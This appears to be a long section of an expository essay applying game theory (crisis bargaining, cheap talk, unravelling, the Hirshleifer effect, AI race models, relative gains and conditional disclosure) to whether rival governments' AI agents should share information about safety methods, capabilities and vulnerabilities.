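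A mediator who could not check B's costs would face a similar difficulty. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) shows that an arrangement that always keeps the peace must give a leader the same payoff whatever private information the leader has, because otherwise some leaders would misreport it. Here, guaranteed peace requires giving every B 0.35, including one that would have accepted 0.1. That would leave A with 0.65, and at q = 0.5 A prefers the 0.7 it expects from taking the risk.

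### When both sides know everything and still fight

In the worked example, the only obstacle to a settlement is A's uncertainty about B. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build artificial superintelligence and argues that the inability to make binding agreements is a greater danger than private information.

A version of Fearon's own model shows how large a shift in strength is enough to cause a preventive attack. Suppose the frequencies are worth 1 in every period, the winner of a fight keeps them for ever, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.8 in the next period and stay there. B's one-off cost of fighting is 0.3, and A knows this. If B fights now, its expected total is 3.7. If it waits, A can give it at most all the frequencies in this period. After that, A will be strong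 enough to leave B only 0.17 per period, which brings B's total to about 2.5, so B attacks now.

Both would do better under a permanent 60-40 division of the band than in this war, but A cannot commit to honoring it once A is stronger. With these numbers, B would attack even if it expected A's chance of winning to rise to only slightly above 0.67. Better information about A's progress would not prevent an attack and could prompt one.

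An advantage from striking first can cause the same problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. A would keep to a settlement only if its share were at least 0.65, and a low-cost B would do so only if A's share were at most 0.5. No division would satisfy both, although both would prefer many divisions to a war in which neither struck first.

Two sides can also draw different conclusions from the same facts. Rational agents with the same information and starting beliefs should agree on who would win, but analysts often disagree. Fearon himself suspects that such disagreements may matter more than secrets about military strength. Leaders who thought a rival's tough stance reflected hidden strength should become less confident of winning during a crisis, but he knows of no clear case in which they did. A's and B's agents could read the same data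 on satellite defences and disagree if one model systematically overestimates how well jamming works.

### Why A cannot simply ask

If uncertainty causes a fight that both sides would like to avoid, A could ask B how much fighting would cost it. But a high-cost B has a reason to lie. Suppose that at q = 0.5 A believed the answer and demanded 0.65 from any B that claimed low costs. A high-cost B would also claim low costs, and would get 0.35 instead of 0.1. A would therefore learn nothing from the answer and go back to demanding 0.9.

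Game theorists call statements like this cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and the listener cannot verify them. Fearon proves that letting B make any announcement it likes changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided A does not choose its demand at random. Repeated dealings can change this if a side that lies loses its reputation.

The crisis of July 1914 is one of his examples. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The statement had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia would have reason to make such threats whether or not it meant to fight.

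In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study cheap talk between an informed sender and a receiver who would prefer somewhat different responses to the same facts. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more informative the messages can be.

Suppose A is warning B about the escaped program, and the danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. B wants its defensive effort to match the danger, but A wants B to do 0.1 more because B's effort also protects A. If each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between B's effort and the effort that side prefers, A can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. B responds with an effort of 0.65 if A says above and 0.15 if A says below. If A tried to give exact figures, it would exaggerate them and B would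 discount them. If A wanted only 0.02 more effort than B did, it could credibly distinguish five levels of danger. If it wanted 0.25 more, B would ignore anything it said.

A government can also back up a statement with a costly action, such as mobilising troops or building weapons. The action is informative only if a government with less resolve would not take it, and such actions often carry a real risk of war. In the worked example, a low-cost B would not take any such action, because without a promise from A it gets 0.35 whether or not A believes it.

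### Proof, and what silence reveals

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with another common assumption in the theory of communication, that people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. That assumption suits cases of verifiable disclosure, in which B can give A evidence that A can check. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under suitable conditions, the sender then reveals everything, even if it doesn't have to. Economists call this process unravelling.

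In the worked example with q at 0.3, suppose A has committed to demanding only 0.6 from a B that proves its costs are low. If no B offered proof, A would demand 0.65 and every B would get 0.35. But a low-cost B can get 0.4 by proving its costs, so it does. A can then infer that a B that offers no proof has high costs, so A demands 0.9 and that B gets 0.1.

With more than two possible costs, the process repeats. The B with the lowest cost proves it, so silence now suggests a higher cost. The B with the next lowest cost then gains by proving its own, and so on until only the B with the highest cost stays silent. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) sums up the mechanism as scepticism towards silence.

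Unravelling can happen even when B's government would rather prevent it, so it does not show that B gains from disclosure. With A's promise and q at 0.3, B's average payoff falls from 0.35 to 0.31. A government that did not yet know its own costs would prefer that nobody could prove them, but it would offer proof if it then learned that they were low.

### Where unravelling stops

Without A's promise, unravelling may not start, because a low-cost B gets 0.35 whether it proves its costs or stays silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies a large class of similar situations, including one where a buyer can reveal how much she values a product before the seller names a final price. If she proves her exact value, the seller charges that full amount.

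They show that voluntary disclosure can then lead to almost any outcome, from full disclosure to none, that an outsider could bring about by deciding in advance what the receiver would learn. In the worked example at q = 0.5, it is an equilibrium for a low-cost B to offer proof, which leads to peace, and also for it to stay silent and fight. At q = 0.3, a low-cost B may offer proof even though it gains nothing, and a high-cost B then loses 0.25. Ali and colleagues find similarly that insurance customers can be worse off with the option to disclose their risk than without it.

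Unravelling can also stop when the receiver has only a few possible responses. In the classic argument, a slightly better seller always gains by proving its quality because the buyer then buys slightly more. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that if the buyer can only buy or not buy, a good seller may not mind being mistaken for a somewhat worse one, as long as the buyer still buys.

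An example in Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), *Withholding Verifiable Information*, illustrates how much a sender can hide. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer takes the full package, which she does if she expects quality of at least 3/4. When quality is above 1/2, the seller can prove that much without revealing the exact figure. The buyer then expects quality of 3/4 on average and takes the full package. The seller therefore sells it half the time, compared with a quarter under full disclosure. A's government could do the same if B were deciding whether to connect to a shared warning system and wanted evidence that A's controls were reliable. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this example, so the theory does not determine which outcome to expect.

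Incomplete disclosure has two older explanations. One is that proof is expensive, so a sender provides it only when the news is good enough to justify the expense. The other is that the receiver is not sure the sender has any evidence, so silence may mean only that the sender has none. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both as a cost of disclosure that only the sender knows, and that is infinite for a sender with no evidence. Unravelling can still happen when the cost is positive, because if extremely bad news is common enough, silence can look so bad that every sender discloses despite the cost.

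The example of A and B shows the effect of such doubts. Suppose again that q is 0.3 and A's promise is in place, and that a low-cost B has a 25 per cent chance of being able to prove its costs without revealing a secret source. A then thinks a silent B has a 36 per cent chance of having high costs, which is just below the threshold of 37.5 per cent, so A demands 0.65 and a high-cost B keeps its costs hidden. If the chance of having usable proof is 50 per cent, A's estimate rises to 46 per cent and it demands 0.9. A low-cost B with no proof then fights, and conflict occurs 35 per cent of the time. There would be no conflict if neither type of B could prove its costs.

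Information about computer networks also goes out of date. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), only the sender knows how old its latest observation is. An extra period of age matters less when the information is already old, so any cost of certifying its age is enough to prevent full disclosure. Senders with fresh information certify its age, while those with sufficiently stale information stay silent. If A stayed silent, B could not tell exactly how old A's latest scan was.

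A sender may also be unable to prove one fact without revealing another. In an example from Clifton, a country's private information consists of its military strength and the details of a secret technology. Unravelling works if the country can prove its strength without revealing the technology, but this may be difficult.

### Who gains from each kind of information

Whether a government's agent should share information depends on what the rival can do with it. The table lists what A could gain or lose by sharing several kinds of information with B when B gives nothing in return.

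| What A could share | Effect on B | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning of an incident** | B can respond in time | Gains if the damage would have spread to A |
| **Safety method** | B has fewer accidents | Gains if those accidents would also have harmed A |
| **Capabilities** | B can judge A's strength, but may also find countermeasures | Gets better terms if A is stronger than B thought, but may lose its advantage |
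| **Resolve** | B can adjust its demands | Gains at most if A is more willing to fight than B thought, and otherwise loses |
| **Weak point in B's networks** | B can repair it | Loses a way in |
| **Weak point in A's own networks** | B gains a way in | Is exposed |

Warnings are the easiest information to share because, as with the escaped program, B's response can also protect A. B may not need to verify a warning, since A has little reason to mislead B if both want nearly the same response.

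Safety methods can be worth sharing for the same reason. If a method reduced the chance of a serious accident in B from 10 to 5 per cent, and the accident would do 8 units of harm to A, sharing the method would reduce the expected harm to A by 0.4 units. If the method also helped B to build more powerful systems, A would have to subtract any resulting loss from that benefit.

Information about capabilities is harder to share because the facts that would persuade a rival are often the ones it could exploit. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, this disagreement was a major cause of the war because it led Russia to refuse Japan's offers of compromise. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies and might have gained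 by sharing it. But Russia had no reason to believe unsupported claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and Japan would have been less likely to win if it had revealed its plans.

Information about resolve mainly affects how the two sides divide the prize. It raises their combined payoff only when it prevents a fight, and the side that discloses it may get none of the increase, as the worked example shows.

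Whether A has reason to share information about a weak point depends on whose systems it is in. A would not normally reveal a weakness in its own networks to a rival, and telling B about a weakness in B's networks helps B at A's expense. But many weak points are in software that both countries use. Suppose A finds one, and the original payoff table applies. If A reports it, both sides repair it and each gets 3. If A keeps it secret and uses it, A gets 5 if B has not found it and 1 if B has found it and uses it too. Reporting is better for A if it thinks the chance that B has also found it is above one half. A's agent therefore has more reason to report a weak point the more likely B's agent is to find it too.

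## When shared information does harm

A decision-maker who receives free information can always ignore it, which is why Blackwell's result rules out an expected loss. A's agent can ignore a report too, but it cannot make B believe it has done so. Once B knows A has the information, B picks its move to suit a better-informed opponent, and A may lose more from that change than it gains from knowing more. Blackwell's result still holds for information A acquires in secret, because B's behaviour then stays the same.

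*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) credits Thomas Schelling with highlighting in 1960 that information can have negative value in strategic interactions. For example, B may gain by sending an ultimatum if B knows that A's agent reads every message, but an ultimatum is pointless if B knows that the agent cannot receive messages.

### Information that destroys an agreement

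Public information can also hurt both sides by removing their reason to insure each other. Suppose A and B are about to compete for a prize, and each is equally likely to be stronger. Without a pact, the stronger side gets 8 and the weaker gets 0. The only pact available gives each side 5. These numbers are illustrative amounts of the prize, and the example assumes for now that neither government minds taking risks.

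If neither side knows which is stronger, each expects 4 without the pact and 5 with it, so both sign. If a public test reveals their strengths before they sign, the stronger side refuses, because it would get 8 without the pact and only 5 with it. The test therefore lowers each side's average from 5 to 4, and the total from 10 to 8.

The pact also collapses if only A learns the result and B knows that A has learned it. A then signs only if it is weaker, so B can infer from A's willingness to sign that B is stronger, and B refuses.

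Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). People who face uncertain losses can gain by insuring each other, but nobody will insure a house once everyone knows it is going to burn down. Hirshleifer concluded that a community should pay nothing to an outsider who offers to tell all its members at once which future will occur. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes the passage and objects that this goes against common sense and experience. Hirshleifer's answer is about people who can only trade what they already have, whereas both governments can use a warning about the escaped program to protect their hospitals. That benefit may far outweigh any lost insurance.

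The pact in the example fails because its terms are fixed. If A and B could divide the 10 as they liked, they could agree after the test to give 9 to the stronger side and 1 to the weaker. Both would prefer this to competing. Each had an even chance of being the stronger, so each would still average 5. The test would then destroy only the insurance, which is the certainty of getting 5 instead of a gamble between 9 and 1. That loss can still be substantial. A government that valued each amount at its square root would value the gamble the same as a certain 4.

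Some terms, such as a ban on a type of weapon, are hard to adjust because there may be nothing to divide. The two sides can still insure themselves against turning out to be the weaker one if they sign before either learns its strength, but only if the pact binds whichever side later proves stronger.

### An informed adviser that makes things worse

Mattsson and colleagues study games between a defender and an attacker in which an AI has information that matters to both and is meant to help the defender. In one game, each player searches one of two places for a treasure worth 1. If only one picks the right place, that player gets the treasure; otherwise, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each averages 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender averages 3/4, but if it tells both, each gets 1/2 again. An advisory about a security flaw in widely used software has the same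 drawback, because attackers can read it too.

The AI can sometimes do better by choosing which facts to publish. Another game has four equally likely situations. In two of them, only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two only the attacker's does. The defender averages 1/2 if the AI publishes everything or nothing, but 3/4 if the AI identifies the situation only when the defender's choice matters.

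Publishing selectively has limits when the players lack computing power rather than facts. Mattsson and colleagues prove that in almost all games where one side's gain is the other's loss, anyone who knows the best defence can find the best attack by solving a set of linear equations. So if an AI's public advice always lets defenders find their best defence, it also lets attackers find their best attack, provided the attackers have at least as much computing power.

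In other games, the defender is worse off with the AI than without it. In the next table, the defender can guess which of two equally likely states is true or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses between plans L and R. The defender's payoff comes first.

| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct guess** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **No guess** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Wrong guess** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

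Without the AI, guessing is too dangerous, so the defender declines. The attacker's best reply is R, and the defender gets 3. If the AI can privately tell the defender the true state, and the attacker knows this, the defender will guess correctly, because that beats declining whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and switches to L, so the defender gets 2. The attacker gets 1 in both cases, so the information hurts the defender without helping the attacker.

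Public proof can do much more damage. In the following game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can publish proof of the defender's actual strength before the attacker chooses.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

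Without the AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the AI, a strong defender's proof deters the attacker, and the defender gets 3. But when the attacker sees no proof, it concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5, and the combined payoff falls from 3.5 to −1.

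The defender would do better if the AI stayed silent in both cases, but the attacker would not believe a promise of silence. If it did, the AI could raise a strong defender's payoff from 2 to 3 by publishing the proof after all. The attacker knows this, so it treats silence as a sign of weakness, as in the unravelling described earlier. To avoid the loss, the AI would have to bind itself to silence before it learned the defender's strength, and the attacker would have to know that it had. A's government could try to do this with a visible mandate that forbids its agent to publish proof of strength, even when the proof would help.

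### Races to build a dangerous technology

Information about capabilities can also change how much safety two rivals give up to win a race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

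A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects the result more than cutting corners does.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With two teams, the equilibrium levels of safety, which cannot exceed 1, are as follows:

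- **Nobody knows any capability, including their own.** If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(2e).
- **Each team knows only its own capability x.** It chooses s = x/(1 + e), so weaker teams take more risk.
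- **Both teams know both capabilities.** Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the laggard has to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would give it an expected s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level at which the laggard has no reason to overtake.

The table applies their formulas for the overall risk of disaster to three cases.

| Enmity e | Importance of capability μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both know both |
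|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this is true in general. But governments usually know something about their own strength, so the difference between the last two columns matters more in practice.

When capabilities are private, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which can happen only if its rival is also weak. When they are public, close races are the danger. With e at 1, a lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more means none. As capability becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter of its previous level when capabilities are private, but only to just over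 half when they are public.

### When knowing the rival's strength makes a race safer

In that model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent if m is 20.

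When decisiveness is high and enmity is strong, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, as in most of the cases above. As decisiveness falls, private knowledge becomes more dangerous than public knowledge. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, this change occurred at an m of about 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chances less, and two states that know their capabilities are close quickly become more careful. Safety improves more slowly when capabilities are private.

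Decisiveness may change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, when American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that extra effort would produce a bomb, and the race had become more secretive and dangerous. In the model, openness about capabilities is therefore safer early in a race than near its end.

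The size of the gap between rivals also matters. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States knew it was slightly behind and sped up its own satellite programme. In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. However, they chose these cases to illustrate their model, and the missile case involved deliberate exaggeration as well as secrecy.

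A state that learns it is far behind may hold back, but this depends on how hostile the rivals are. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Laboratory evidence in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives reason for caution, because players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, while those behind had stronger incentives to take risks. Players' general attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their choices once the researchers accounted for position and earlier play.

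A government might try to disclose capabilities only when the gap is large. But a rival that understood this policy would take silence as a sign that the race was close, which is what the government wanted to hide.

Both race models also assume that the teams or states cannot make agreements and have no control over what they know. If A and B could agree to limit the race, they would need to know enough about each other's systems to check that both were complying. Knowledge that could make an unregulated race more dangerous could therefore also make it possible to regulate the race.

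Learning that a rival has stopped is different from learning how strong it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If the danger is great enough, each firm prefers to stop as long as the other does. But if news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops alone falls behind while the danger continues, so racing forever can be an equilibrium. If firms can detect a stop quickly enough and each knows the other is rational, this equilibrium disappears.

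A modest improvement in how quickly firms detect that a rival has stopped can do harm if each suspects that the other may never stop. In one numerical example, each firm thinks the other is about 8 per cent likely to be rational. If detection takes 3 periods on average, both firms can stop immediately in equilibrium. If it takes 2 periods, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and the only equilibrium is to race for ever. If it takes half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and an endless race is no longer an equilibrium.

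The level of danger can matter more than the speed of detection. In their later model of firms that keep pace with safety research, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is impossible, however short the detection delay, if the risk from racing is too low, and possible at any delay if the risk is high enough. The length of the delay determines whether pacing is possible only when the risk is between those levels.

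### What competing firms share

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets with a few large firms. In the 1980s Xavier Vives, Esther Gal-Or and others found that a firm's incentive to share information depends on what the information is about and how the firms compete.

Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and one has information the other lacks. In the first case, the information is about demand. Production costs nothing, and the price is total output subtracted from either 15 or 9, which are equally likely. In the second case, the information is about the informed firm's own cost. The price is 15 minus total output, the rival's cost is 3 per unit, and the informed firm's is either 0 or 6. The table gives average profits.

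| | Informed firm | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, kept secret** | 18.25 | 16 |
| **Demand, shared** | 17 | 17 |
| **Own cost, kept secret** | 18.25 | 16 |
| **Own cost, shared** | 20 | 17 |

When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a rival that learns demand is high will produce more, at the time when the informed firm has most to gain from the market. The rival will produce less if it learns that the informed firm's cost is low. The informed firm therefore does better to hide what it knows about demand and share what it knows about its own cost. If firms that sell similar products compete by setting prices instead, both conclusions reverse, because a rival that expects low prices cuts its own. In 1996 Michael Raith published a general model that derives these apparently conflicting results from a few common principles.

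Governments should ask whether the rival would back down or step up its efforts. A policy of revealing its strength benefits A on average if B backs down when A looks strong, but hurts A if B builds up its own forces instead. News that a technology is easier or more valuable than expected resembles news of high demand, because it encourages both sides to pursue the technology.

Firms are an imperfect model for governments, though. These results assume that a firm decides whether to share before it knows whether its news is good or bad, and then reports truthfully. An industry body can collect firms' reports, and auditors can check them. Rival governments have fewer ways to bind themselves to a disclosure policy, and more reason to suspect that a report is false. Firms in these models also care only about their own profits, and their mistakes do not cause disasters for everyone.

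### A test for what to share

Before A's agent shares an item without an agreement, it can ask four questions:

1. **What is the most harmful use B could make of it?** The item passes if A would be no worse off even then.
2. **Would either side refuse a useful pact if both knew it?** If so, A should wait until the pact is signed and binding.
3. **Would it reveal that the two sides are close in a race where a small lead is decisive?** If so, A should keep it for an agreement that limits the race.
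4. **What would B infer when A shares nothing of this kind?** If silence would hurt A, A needs a visible rule, fixed in advance, about when its agent shares such information.

Instructions for removing the escaped program should be safe to share. The worst B could do is release the program again, and A already knows how to remove it. The instructions also reveal little about which side is stronger. Routine reports at fixed times would make silence easier to interpret.

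Telling B about a weak point in shared software fails the first question if B could exploit it before A has repaired its own systems, so A should make its repairs first. Sharing a comparison of the two sides' best AI systems is likely to fail the second and third questions. Sharing proof that A's defences are strong can fail the fourth, because B may attack when A doesn't provide it.

Information that could do harm if shared may still be useful in a trade. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, and the leader may then gain more from a safer race than it loses by sharing.

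## Obstacles that come from rivalry between the governments

Rivalry gives A's agent reason to withhold information because of what B could do with it. It can also block agreements that would benefit both governments. A may turn down a deal because B would gain more from it, because checking compliance would expose A's weak points, or because A expects B to break the deal once B is stronger. Even without these worries, officials may lack the authority to carry out an agreement, or may not believe what the other side tells them.

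### When the rival gains more

Suppose government A has a method that makes AI agents less likely to exceed their instructions. If A shares it with rival government B, B gains 5, and A gains 3 because fewer accidents spread from B's networks to A's. A would share the method if it cared only about its own gain. But if A subtracts k times B's gain from its own, it values sharing at 3 − 5k, so it shares only if k is below 0.6.

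B can make the deal more attractive to A by giving something back, perhaps a concession on satellite frequencies. If B transfers 1 to A, each side gains 4, and A values the deal at 4 − 4k, which is positive whenever k is below 1. With a k of 0.8 on both sides, the transfer raises A's valuation from −1 to 0.8 and lowers B's from 2.6 to 0.8, so both prefer the deal to no deal. No transfer can help when k is 1, because the two valuations always add up to 8(1 − k), which is then zero, as in the constant-sum game.

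In the late 1980s, the political scientist Joseph Grieco used the problem of relative gains to challenge theories that expected states to cooperate whenever both gained. In his formula, a state values cooperation at its own gain minus a weight times how much more its rival gains. If sharing would bring state A a gain of 3 and its rival a gain of 5, A would value sharing at 3 minus twice the weight, and would share if the weight were below 1.5. If the rival made a transfer to A that closed the gap, A would share whatever the weight.

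Robert Powell argued in 1991 that a state should care about the gap because a rival may later turn its advantage into force or the threat of force. On this view, the weight a government places on the gap depends more on its situation than on its character. Suppose sharing the method gives B two units more than it gives A. If each unit of that lead lets B extract 0.2 units of concessions from A, A loses only 0.4 units to B's lead and should share. If each unit lets B extract 2, A loses 4 and should refuse.

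The weight therefore depends on the technology. A method that stops medical systems from misreading scans gives B little to threaten A with, while one that makes cyber agents more reliable could also make them better at attacking. Many safety methods have some effect of this kind. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can also improve its performance. Good defences also reduce the weight, because they make B's lead harder to use.

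Duncan Snidal showed, also in 1991, that relative gains matter less when there are more states. Suppose A has three equally important rivals and compares its own gain with their average gain. If A shares the method only with B, the rivals' average gain is 5/3, and A benefits as long as k is below 1.8. Refusing also becomes riskier, because B can work with another state. Suppose B and C gained 4 each from an exchange that excluded A. With k at 0.8, A would value that result at about −2.1, compared with about 1.7 from sharing with B.

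Snidal's argument is less reassuring about the United States and China, because no other country is as close to the front of AI development. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group, who says China sees an American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. A government that feels safely ahead may worry less about its rival's gains. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. That could change if the talks seemed to be narrowing the lead.

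### When checking an agreement exposes weak points

Inspectors who can tell whether a government is hiding intrusion tools will probably also learn how it defends its networks. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this trade-off between transparency and security helps explain why arms control is so rare.

The payoff table shows how the trade-off can rule out an agreement. Suppose A and B meet once, and inspection catches a side that presses with probability d, early enough for the other side to press too. Pressing in secret is then worth 5 − 4d and restraint is worth 3, so inspection deters a breach only if d is at least 0.5. Suppose inspection also lowers the inspected side's payoff by c × d, because more thorough inspectors find more weak points. Mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each side than mutual pressing, so both accept inspection only if c × d is below 2. Since d must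 be at least 0.5, no agreement is possible if c is 4 or more.

If pressing alone were worth 21 instead of 5, d would have to be at least 0.9, and c would have to be below about 2.2. A stronger temptation to cheat requires more intrusive inspections, whose cost is more likely to exceed the benefit of the agreement.

Governments can sometimes limit what inspectors see. As Bucknall and colleagues describe, the Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. This works when a low-resolution picture is enough to reveal a breach but too coarse to show other secrets. Inspections of cyber tools cannot be limited by resolution in this way, because the files that would prove a breach may be stored beside the files that describe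 a country's defences.

### How conditional disclosure works

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies what two sides can achieve when neither can reveal the useful part of its information without revealing other information too. In the paper's example, two countries are close to war over territory, and the first doesn't know whether the second's army is weak or strong. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assessed its army would learn which.

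Suppose that A is the uninformed country, that the territory is worth 1, and that each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. B would win with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so a fight is worth 0.5 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one. A thinks B is 30 per cent likely to be strong and makes a single offer. If A offers 0.5, B accepts in either case and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.2, only a weak B accepts, but A averages 0.65. A therefore offers 0.2, and a strong B goes to war.

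A strong B could try to avoid the war by admitting inspectors to prove its strength, but A would then also learn where B's weak point is. Suppose that if A attacked the weak point, A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.15, and that if A attacked the wrong place, A would lose 0.2. A would then attack only if it knew the location. If a strong B admitted inspectors, it would receive an offer of 0.5 but then lose 0.15 in the attack, so it does better to keep them out and fight.

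DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution makes disclosure depend on a commitment from the other side. It has four steps:

1. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that fixes what it will disclose and do in response to the other side's device.
2. If the two devices are the agreed pair, each discloses its side's private information to the other.
3. The devices then carry out the agreed settlement. Here, A might give a strong B 0.6 and a weak B 0.2, and leave the weak point alone.
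4. If one side submits a different device, the other side's device discloses nothing to it and punishes it. B's device would reject any offer and fight, and A's device would offer nothing.

A strong B now gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, a weak B still gets 0.2, and A's average rises from 0.65 to 0.68. Neither side gains by submitting a different device. If A did so, it would have to fight whether B was strong or weak, for an average of 0.51. If B did so, it would get only what it expects from a war.

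B has to check A's device before disclosing its own weak point. Otherwise A could refuse the settlement and still attack the weak point, which would raise A's payoff from refusing to 0.61. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that an earlier proposal, in which devices disclosed their information unconditionally, supports fewer agreements for this reason.

They prove a folk theorem for such devices. Any outcome that the two sides can jointly produce is an equilibrium for some pair of devices, provided each side gets at least what it could secure against a rival that punished it and kept its own information secret. This condition must hold whatever private information each side has. These equilibria include efficient outcomes that promises alone could not support.

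Promises alone would fail here because a weak B would lie to get a better offer. Verified disclosure prevents this, so A can offer the two types different shares.

### What conditional disclosure requires

A must be unable to use the weak point after learning about it. In Clifton's version of the example, B reveals its military strength and a secret technology. In return, A agrees to settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds as a war, and not to use what it has learned about the technology to harm B. B can easily see whether A accepts the result of the lottery. But A has to keep the second promise for as long as the technology matters, and its officials cannot forget what they know.

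Keeping the secret from A's government would be safer. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that both agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report only the decisions and any information that the devices have agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. A's agent would then learn what share to offer without learning where B's weak point is.

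Reading an agent's code may reveal its private information as well as its strategy, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest keeping the two in separate modules. Even a perfect box could show only what the agent believes. If B's government had loaded false figures about its army into its agent, an honest copy of the agent would repeat them. The theorem does not address this problem because it assumes that every disclosure is true.

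Requiring devices to match exactly also fails easily, as it did for the programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's simulating program so that it also discloses private information. A rival can gain a little when the program cooperates without checking. If the program does this with a probability of 1 per cent, the rival can gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's largest payoff by departing from the arrangement. The limit rises to about 11 per cent if the probability is 5 per cent.

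*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that agents may find it impractical to reveal their strategies or source code, and that their commitments may prove incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept much of this. They describe their framework as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution meets, and they doubt that separately trained neural networks will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Rival governments may be unwilling to let their developers coordinate.

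### Mediators and cryptography

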